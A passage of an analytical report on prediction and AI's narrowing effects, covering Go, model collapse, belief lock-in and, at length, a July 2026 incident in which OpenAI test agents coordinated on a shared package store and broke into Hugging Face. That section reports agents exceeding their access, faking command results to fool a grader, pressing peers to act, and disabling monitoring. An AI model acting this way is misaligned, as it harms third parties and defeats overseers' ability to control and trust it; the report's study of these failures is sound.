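Here z(u) is a participant's data now, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, E is the expected value and dist is a chosen measure of distance. In the bank's loop, suppose g is 0.5, the bank currently predicts 20 defaults per 1,000 borrowers and it could choose any prediction between 0 and 40. It could change its prediction by at most 20, which would change the number of defaults per 1,000 by 10. If dist measures the change in a borrower's chance of default, the bank's performative power is one percentage point.

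A firm with no performative power has to take people as they are and can only learn to predict them better. Hardt and colleagues compare it to a company that has to accept the market price. A firm with a lot of power can also steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. For example, a video platform might reward creators whose videos are all alike, because their audiences are easier to predict. This would narrow the range of outcomes the platform expects, and might do so by reducing the choices that viewers and creators have.

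Researchers can estimate a minimum for this power without a full model of the market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report an online experiment in which consistently ranking a search result lower distorted the traffic to the top position by as much as 66%. In a thought experiment, they combine this figure with assumptions about how many of a shopping site's visitors come from Google and how often the site ranks near the top. They conclude that Google could influence about 30% of the site's incoming traffic. Only the 66% was measured, so the 30% illustrates the method and is not an estimate for any actual site.

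In a theoretical model by Hardt and colleagues, a monopoly can have a great deal of performative power, and more if it can tailor decisions to individuals. Alternatives reduce this power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes are enough to bring it to zero. Lending may not work this way, because if every bank in a country buys its scores from the same company, a borrower who changes banks gets the same score. Counting the banks would then greatly overstate how much choice the borrower has.

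### A device that does the opposite

The argument that a correct public forecast exists requires the response to change without jumps as the forecast changes. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, examines a device that breaks this condition. It flashes a red light when given the prediction that it will flash green, and a green light when given the prediction that it will flash red. Such a device is easy to build and can be completely deterministic.

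Suppose a predictor knows the laws of physics and has unlimited computing power. Even in a deterministic world, whatever it tells the device about which light will flash will be wrong, because the device acts only after it has received the prediction.

No one can announce a correct forecast to the device, but a predictor who keeps the forecast secret from it can be right. So can a bystander who hears someone tell the device "green" and expects red. Each announcement leads to exactly one result, so the device gives no reason to think that the future is unsettled.

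Ismael explains why this is consistent with determinism. Only the complete state of the world fixes what happens later, and a predictor inside the universe can never know that its information is complete. Something it has not recorded could always affect the result, such as a signal from a region so distant that its light has not yet arrived. Determinism therefore doesn't imply that anyone inside the universe could predict everything. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that the puzzle has no bearing on determinism or on whether deterministic systems are predictable, and shows only that nobody can make a prediction while also acting to disprove it. The two disagree about what the puzzle shows about determinism, but both allow the device to be fully deterministic.

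Perdomo and colleagues describe a retraining loop that behaves the same way. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. No prediction is stable, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 without end. Each prediction is wrong, although anyone who notices the pattern could predict every outcome correctly.

A forecaster can sometimes avoid making a forecast that proves itself wrong by announcing a probability. Suppose a different device uses random numbers to flash green with probability 1 − p when the announced probability of green is p. A forecast of 50% is correct, but it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which of the two lights will flash, the most possible.

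Large groups of borrowers are unlikely to react as abruptly as Ismael's device. Even if each person changes behaviour suddenly at some interest rate, that rate will differ from person to person, so the total changes more smoothly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly note that models with perfectly rational borrowers predict sharp jumps that often don't match real behaviour. A lender predicting default rates for thousands of people therefore has a better chance of finding a fixed point than one telling a single stubborn customer what they will do.

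There may also be several fixed points. If a forecast that a bank will collapse can set off a run, a forecast that it will survive may also come true by keeping depositors calm. Dupuy's "projected time" relies on people settling on one such forecast. Ismael observes that when any forecast would make itself true, a forecaster can choose the one whose effects it prefers. The forecaster then decides for everyone affected, and a record of accurate forecasts would be no evidence that it chose well.

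## Language models, Go programs and the variety of human work

A credit-scoring model changes borrowers through the interest rates they pay. Language models and game-playing programs can change people more directly, because people copy ideas and moves from them. Many researchers worry that this causes homogenisation, a loss of variety across people or works even if each one improves. Homogenisation narrows the range of works an observer expects to see, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the range of what could happen to a society.

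### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Professional games are well recorded, and superhuman play has a clear starting date of March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Leela, a strong program that anyone could use, followed in February 2017.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each game, they found the first move that made the sequence of play differ from every earlier game in their data. The earlier this move came, the more novel they considered the game. Novelty had been falling slowly for decades, since the growing number of earlier games makes it harder to play something new, but it rose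 sharply after 2016.

The new moves also became better. Shin and colleagues used another program, KataGo, to score each move by how it affected the player's chance of winning. Novel moves scored about 0.61 points below other moves before AlphaGo, and about 0.09 points below them afterwards. Novelty also rose among moves that differed from the one KataGo scored highest, so players were not just memorising the programs' choices.

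Openings nevertheless became more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight moves in a corner of the board, using 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of play for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37%. The chance that two randomly chosen corners follow the same pattern rose from about 0.5% to about 5%, which is like going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. The best players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the bottom tenth.

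These results are compatible because Shin and colleagues looked at the whole board and Choi and colleagues looked at one corner. If each of the four corners can follow one of 20 patterns, there are 160,000 possible combinations, most of which nobody has played. A measure of novelty also rises when players break with the past, even if they all do so in the same way.

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) found a much smaller effect. Beheim analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. The analysis covered the first two moves of each game, so the small effect may mean that AI changed how players continue in a corner more than where they begin. Beheim also links a recent decline in variety to players competing in a few large groups instead of many small ones. This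 could explain a gradual decline, but it less easily explains the sudden jump that Choi and colleagues found after 15 stable years.

Some of the variety may have moved to later in the game. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare with a program. According to *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), which covers games from 1980 to 2026, professionals now keep different parts of the board more dependent on one another, as the programs do. That makes positions more complicated, though not necessarily more varied. The new openings are easier to predict, but they also leave the two sides more evenly balanced, so the winner of a game between equal players is no easier to predict than before.

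### Stories and metaphors

In Go, researchers could only compare play before and after AI. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran an experiment with a control group. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and randomly assigned them to get no help, one story idea from GPT-4 if they wanted it, or up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

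Stories by writers who could ask for five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser measured variety with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scored each story from 0 to 100 on its similarity to the average of the others in its group. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores covered a range of only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

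The experiment gives good evidence that AI ideas caused the convergence, but all the ideas came from one model and the writers used them only once. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) objects that studies of this kind cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. Such studies show that AI can reduce variety, but they don't show which ways of using it would preserve variety.

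Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different language models often give similar answers, which limits how much variety people can restore by using several of them. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that two answers' embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, the models mostly compared it to a river.

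Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are hard to interpret without a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues give a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts, but only as a reference for the scale. Any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format. Using the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues report that about 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some of the effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

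Even after this criticism, the models don't look very inventive. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90.2% of the original answers they examined compared time to a river. But this is also one of the oldest human metaphors, and nobody had asked people the same question under similar conditions. They tried a small pilot with people but abandoned it as a comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

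*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added about two to eight times as much to collective variety as essays by GPT-4 did. GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, which is a more extreme case than people writing with its help.

Rewording a prompt makes models' answers a little more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, the answers spread out in many more directions in the embedding. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The models may have expressed much the same ideas in new words.

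### The range of topics in science

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that applied AI, mostly older forms of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

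One study measured the range of topics by placing papers in an embedding and calculating the "diameter" of random batches. Batches of papers that used AI had a median diameter 4.63% smaller than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. The most likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it concentrate on those topics.

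Hao and colleagues conclude that adopting AI shrinks the range of topics that science studies, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They compare AI papers with other papers from the same period, not with the papers that would exist without AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding papers to a collection can't narrow the range of topics it covers. The range would shrink only if AI drew scientists or money away from subjects with little data. That is plausible, since young scientists have an obvious reason to choose work that will be cited more, but it would need separate evidence.

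*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI also scores higher on two measures of novelty, though the result depends on how scientists use AI. As with Go, a paper can be more novel than earlier papers while resembling other new ones. Both studies are observational, and scientists who chose to use AI may already have differed from their colleagues.

AI systems that conduct whole studies could produce a different pattern. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) notes that earlier work had not directly tested whether such systems make research more uniform, and reports that the agents it examined used diverse methods but reached consistent empirical results. If agents reach the same answer by different methods, that may be a sign that the answer is right, but it could also come from a shared bias.

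### Models that learn from their own output

People copy from language models, and companies then train new models on text that includes the output of earlier models and writing by people who used them. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that training on model-written text reduces variety and that using models makes people more alike. These effects could form a feedback loop.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described an extreme result they called model collapse. Models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation, and rare cases tend to disappear first. A normal distribution can illustrate why.

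Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. They then draw 100 numbers from the fitted distribution, fit another one, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since that mean is a little closer to the sample than the true mean is, the estimate is too low by 1% on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13% of the original variance.

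Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers usually keep old data. If each round adds 100 new numbers to all the earlier ones, the expected variance after n rounds is the starting variance times the product of 1 − 1/(100k²) for k from 1 to n. It never falls below about 98% of its starting value, even though the original numbers make up only 1% of the data after 100 rounds. Each new batch is a smaller share of the whole than the last, so its errors matter less.

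This is a good answer to collapse caused by random sampling, but a weaker one if models are systematically less varied than their training data. *Narrowing the Horizon* says that researchers most consistently blame this loss of variety on post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. The table, calculated for this report as an illustration, gives the average variance of the fitted distribution if each model's output has a standard deviation 10% smaller than that of the distribution fitted to its data.

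| Training data | Model's output | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | As varied as the fit | 90% | 37% | almost none |
| All data so far | As varied as the fit | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Latest output only | 10% narrower | 14% | almost none | almost none |
| All data so far | 10% narrower | 68% | 44% | 28% |

In that case, keeping the old data slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Developers can do better by giving original human text extra weight or by collecting new text from people, though new text helps less if the people writing it got their ideas from a model.

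### Beliefs that return to their owners

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to beliefs. It uses "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent, rather than to mean control over who governs. In its model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person takes a new, imperfect measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI has learned from everyone's earlier estimates, but people treat its answer as independent evidence and so count their own evidence again.

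With N − 1 people and one AI, the group almost certainly settles on a wrong value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. The left side is the gain of one trip around the loop, from people to the AI and back. With 100 people, the gain is exactly 1 when both weights are 0.1. If the weights are even slightly higher, the group's confidence in its early evidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it.

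In the theorem, "wrong" only means not exactly right, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The theorem doesn't establish how large the error will be, and the group might settle very close to the truth if the early measurements were good. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people can check facts elsewhere and may give an opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group.

They then simulated the loop using a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, for both 100 agents and an authority that summarised the agents' opinions and reported them back. On all four political and social topics, divided opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and neither the agents nor the authority could look anything up.

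Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured variety by how far apart the concepts in people's messages lay in a large tree of ideas. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend also turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

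Some of these changes could have occurred because people switched models or found new uses for a chatbot, even if their beliefs stayed the same. Messages to a chatbot are also a poor record of someone's opinions. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why variety fell after updates.

### Rigid connections

In 1976 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster conjectured that the more rigid the links between people in such a loop are, the more the whole system will seem to its members to have a life of its own, beyond their control. He called these links more rigid, or "trivial", the less an observer learns from one person's behaviour after seeing everyone else's. Dupuy and two colleagues later proved a version of the conjecture in a formal setting.

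When an audience claps in unison, for example, a listener who hears most of them can predict when the rest will clap, but one person would find it very hard to change the tempo. The listener expects a narrow range of outcomes, and any one person can bring about only a narrow range. The audience could still change the tempo together if they all wanted a different one and could agree on it.

This fits the loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* better than the experiment with stories. In the loop, each person's belief affects everyone else's through the AI. The stories were alike because their writers drew on the same source, not because they reacted to one another, and any of them could have ignored the suggestion. A Go professional can still play an opening from 2010, although an opponent who has studied with a program may be better prepared to punish it.

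### Narrower culture and wider history

Even if culture becomes more uniform, history may not become more predictable. Suppose many people separately run the procedure from the worked case of model collapse, using only the latest output in each round. After 100 rounds, each distribution keeps on average about 37% of the original variance. But the centres of the distributions have drifted apart by chance, and the variance between them is about 63% of the original, so the total is unchanged. Each run ends with a narrow culture, but someone trying at the start to guess a number from the final round would still face the full original variance.

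This would be an example of the weak version of action-induced indeterminacy, because which narrow culture emerged would depend on small early accidents. But that holds only if accidents decide the direction. If every model instead drifts towards the same popular answer, such as comparing time to a river, each culture becomes less varied and the possible cultures become more alike. Current evidence fits this second possibility better, at least for metaphors. In Go, too, the direction probably depends more on which moves win than on chance, since later programs learned to play without studying human games.

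Similarity between people's choices can also make a society's collective decisions less predictable. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* cites work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people rely on the same system and so make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each choose between two options with equal probability. If they choose independently, the share choosing the first option has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If each pair of choices has a correlation of just 0.1, because people consult the same model, the standard deviation is ten times as large, about 16 points. An observer who could ask the model beforehand would avoid much of this uncertainty, and the model's developers might be able to remove it by deciding what the model recommends.

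A uniform society may also have fewer ideas to try when something goes wrong. Ashby's law says that a regulator with fewer responses can counter fewer disturbances, so a loss of variety could let more disturbances affect outcomes that matter. But this depends on which ideas people can still find and use, and there may be many more of these than people use now. For example, Choi and colleagues measured how often Go players chose each opening, but the old openings remain in books and databases.

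Lost variety can also return. Beheim describes a surge of new Go openings in the early twentieth century and a decline during the Cold War, both long before AI could have caused them. A player today can revive an abandoned opening with only the old game records and an opponent who hasn't prepared for it.

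## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents can also copy one another. In July 2026, this copying helped turn a test at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, into an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can use a particular flaw in a program to break in and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do and what protection a release would need. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. It intended them to have no contact with one another or the internet.

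Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI analysing the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They broke in by combining previously unknown software flaws with login details that people had left exposed online.

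The damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to tests of this kind. The agents also obtained internal credentials and some of the company's private code.

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. Many already had a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read a paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would also check how they got them. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test, and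 OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. Some agents did search for solutions, but the scoring explanation better accounts for why agents that had their flags kept going.

### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own model on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier chances to notice what was happening.

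| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the board's existence or importance |
| 27 June | Agents on ExploitGym using a message board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the package store, which then crashed | Staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July |
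| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The people who restarted the test therefore did not foresee a message board that colleagues had seen six weeks earlier. Their uncertainty was epistemic, and a conversation between the two teams could have reduced it.

Outsiders had also published warnings about much of the behaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. OpenAI itself had described a small precedent in its September 2024 safety report for the o1 model. The target of a security exercise had failed to start, which made the task impossible as set. The model looked around the network, found a control interface that someone had left open and used this extra access to get the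 flag.

Similar behaviour appeared in other tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described incidents involving the institute as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

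Behaviour that is rare in a single agent can be almost certain to occur somewhere in a large batch. At a rate of 8% per run, an operator who made thirty independent runs would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one with an unsanctioned action. Even if only one agent in 1,000 misbehaved, a batch of 20,000 would contain about twenty that did.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI could have known about these tasks beforehand, and its staff had already seen the messages. Both facts count against OpenAI's description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

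No one seems to have published a forecast of the whole event, however. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called it a "predictable result" of OpenAI's culture. Both can be right, because someone could have predicted that agents given impossible tasks would break rules without predicting that 700 of them would attack this particular company.

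### How the agents responded to the test and to one another

ExploitGym was meant to measure the agents, but what they read about it changed their behaviour. Their expectations about the grader were wrong, but they acted on them, much as people act on a published forecast. They also looked for ways to alter the records the grader might read. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues analysed, agents had faked the result of at least one command. The fakes the researchers found were small trials, but a test gives less information if its subjects can edit the results.

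The investigation had a similar weakness. The messages and transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors and often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the agents' analysis was deliberately misleading.

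The agents also changed one another's behaviour. One sent out about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and others passed the work on. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

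About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, and the share then rose above 90%. Someone who knew about the board could have predicted fairly confidently what the next agent to arrive would do, but the size of the attack was much harder to predict beforehand. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 58% chance of joining, the number who joined would almost always be within about 50 of 700. If they followed one another, the number could be close to zero or close to 1,200.

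OpenAI says reinforcement learning before the test may have contributed to the behaviour. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so successful cheating can make later versions more likely to cheat.

Some parts of the outcome look less dependent on chance than others. With so many agents having access to the same store, some kind of message board was likely. After OpenAI erased the old board, agents used different methods to create two new ones on 8 July, about six hours apart. The agent that started the second new board didn't know about the first new one.

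The attack on Hugging Face seems to have depended more on accidents. It grew out of one agent's request for login details, and another agent happened to find some that worked. Without those details, the agents might have spent those days on their other attempts to fool the grader, or attacked a different company. This fits the weak version of action-induced indeterminacy. Running the same test many times in a sealed environment would show how often a comparable attack occurs.

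### Paused training, new safeguards and a lawsuit

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and all training and use of the main model on 25 July. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training runs were still on hold. OpenAI also introduced tighter isolation and monitoring. The isolation restricts every agent in the same way and requires no information about what they are doing. The monitoring works by feedback. Software reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, and for the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

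OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may do worse on a different kind of incident. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is good evidence that the conditions of the July test made such behaviour much more common than in ordinary use.

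The new arrangements soon faced a real case when, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. Detection was much faster than in July, when eleven days passed between the first internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. But stopping the agent still took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for its most severe alerts.

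In September OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because an internal research model had exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that later that month the company barred its most advanced models from the internet during training. In the same week, METR and Redwood announced that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

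In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed urged the company to keep its promise to host independent auditors permanently. They had worked on monitoring its models and believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety first. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, the company denied this, accused them of a breach of trust and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

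California subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November, seeking financial penalties and a court order to change its practices. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegations. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks. It may also reflect OpenAI's review of old records, so it does not show that such incidents became more frequent after July. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

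### A surprise or a contained error

The break-in gives some support to Arendt's claim that action starts processes nobody can predict. OpenAI set out to measure its models' skill, and within a week the agents had formed working groups and attacked another company. More could happen to Hugging Face that month than if OpenAI had not restarted the test, and Hugging Face had no say in that decision. But people had already described many of the elements of the attack, so the case gives little support to the strong version of the claim, that nobody could have listed the result as a possibility beforehand.

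The other reading is that OpenAI made an error that had limited consequences and taught operators what to watch for. Without the test, the model would still have had the same tendencies, and people might have discovered them later in a more capable system. An operator may now expect a wider range of outcomes from its next test than it did in June. That estimate is less reassuring but better, because June's expectations were too narrow and left out a danger that is now known.

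This second reading is convincing about what people learned, but less so about whether they have removed the danger. METR has called for investigations into the causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether a developer's remedies would work. Wijk and colleagues did not examine either question. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes another difficulty. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

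To control AI agents, operators need monitors that the agents can't switch off. If the monitors work on most days, operators will catch ordinary misbehaviour quickly and outcomes will vary less. But if agents disable the monitors, staff could again learn of an attack from its victim.

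## AI-run institutions that could fix values for the long term

If developers learn to make AI agents that reliably do what their operators want, attacks like the one on Hugging Face should become rare. Whoever controlled such agents would have a staff that never disobeys or dies. Several writers argue that such a staff could hold a society to one set of values for millions of years, and so narrow the range of possible far futures more than any earlier technology could.

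### A single power at the highest level

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It might be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. A moral code could also qualify if it required its followers to favour one another and everyone came to follow it.

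Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. People have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and then to international bodies, and better surveillance or a decisive lead in AI could complete the trend. But cryptography might make central control harder.

A singleton doesn't have to narrow the range of futures, because it could let its inhabitants vote on its goals or deliberately encourage variety among them. But *What is lock in* cites the physicist Jess Riedel's point that a singleton's values are locked in if they are stable. Even without stable values, a singleton lacks some ordinary safeguards. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to a better-run neighbour. Bostrom warned that these safeguards would not help if a singleton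 went wrong.

### Lock-in as a loss of uncertainty

Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, admitted that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) set out the argument in detail in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

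They compare five views of the next million years or more:

- Humanity will almost certainly die out.
- Evolution will drive intelligent life to reproduce as much as possible.
- Moral reflection will lead intelligent life to one particular goal.
- The choices of intelligent life will always remain unpredictable.
- People could stabilise society in many different forms, so what happens early on decides what lasts.

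If any of the first three is right, the far future is already largely settled, and if the fourth is right, it never will be. Finnveden and colleagues defend the fifth, that important features of the future are not settled today but could be fairly soon.

They define a feature of the long-term future as locked in once far fewer possibilities for it have a non-trivial probability than before. These are the probabilities that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still being unable to predict things like the weather. The philosopher Toby Ord's earlier definition concerns what people could choose to change rather than what an observer expects, and requires that key aspects of civilisation be almost impossible to change. If a ruler could abolish a constitution but almost certainly never will, the constitution is locked in on the first definition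 but not on Ord's.

### How an institution could keep its goals

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to foreign armies after 12 years. Other governments fell to their own soldiers, or changed course when a leader died or new technology favoured different values. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all these causes of change.

An institution would need an exact record of its goals. Written text is a poor way to keep one. Readers of the Bible, for example, can't ask its writers about dilemmas they never considered. The institution could instead store whole minds and consult them whenever a new dilemma arose. These might be emulations of human brains, or AI systems that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders.

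Engineers could protect the record by keeping several copies and restoring whatever most of them agree on. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a similar method for decisions, in which many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and the majority decides. The table, calculated here for illustration, gives the chance of a wrong majority if each copy goes wrong 1% of the time. The last column adds a 0.1% chance that something misleads every copy at once.

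| Copies | Independent errors only | With a shared error as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 770 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 990 |
| 7 | about 1 in 2.9 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Running extra copies of an AI system greatly reduces the risk from independent errors but does little about errors that all the copies share. Keeping the copies far apart prevents an earthquake from destroying them all, but an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others, and most of the OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

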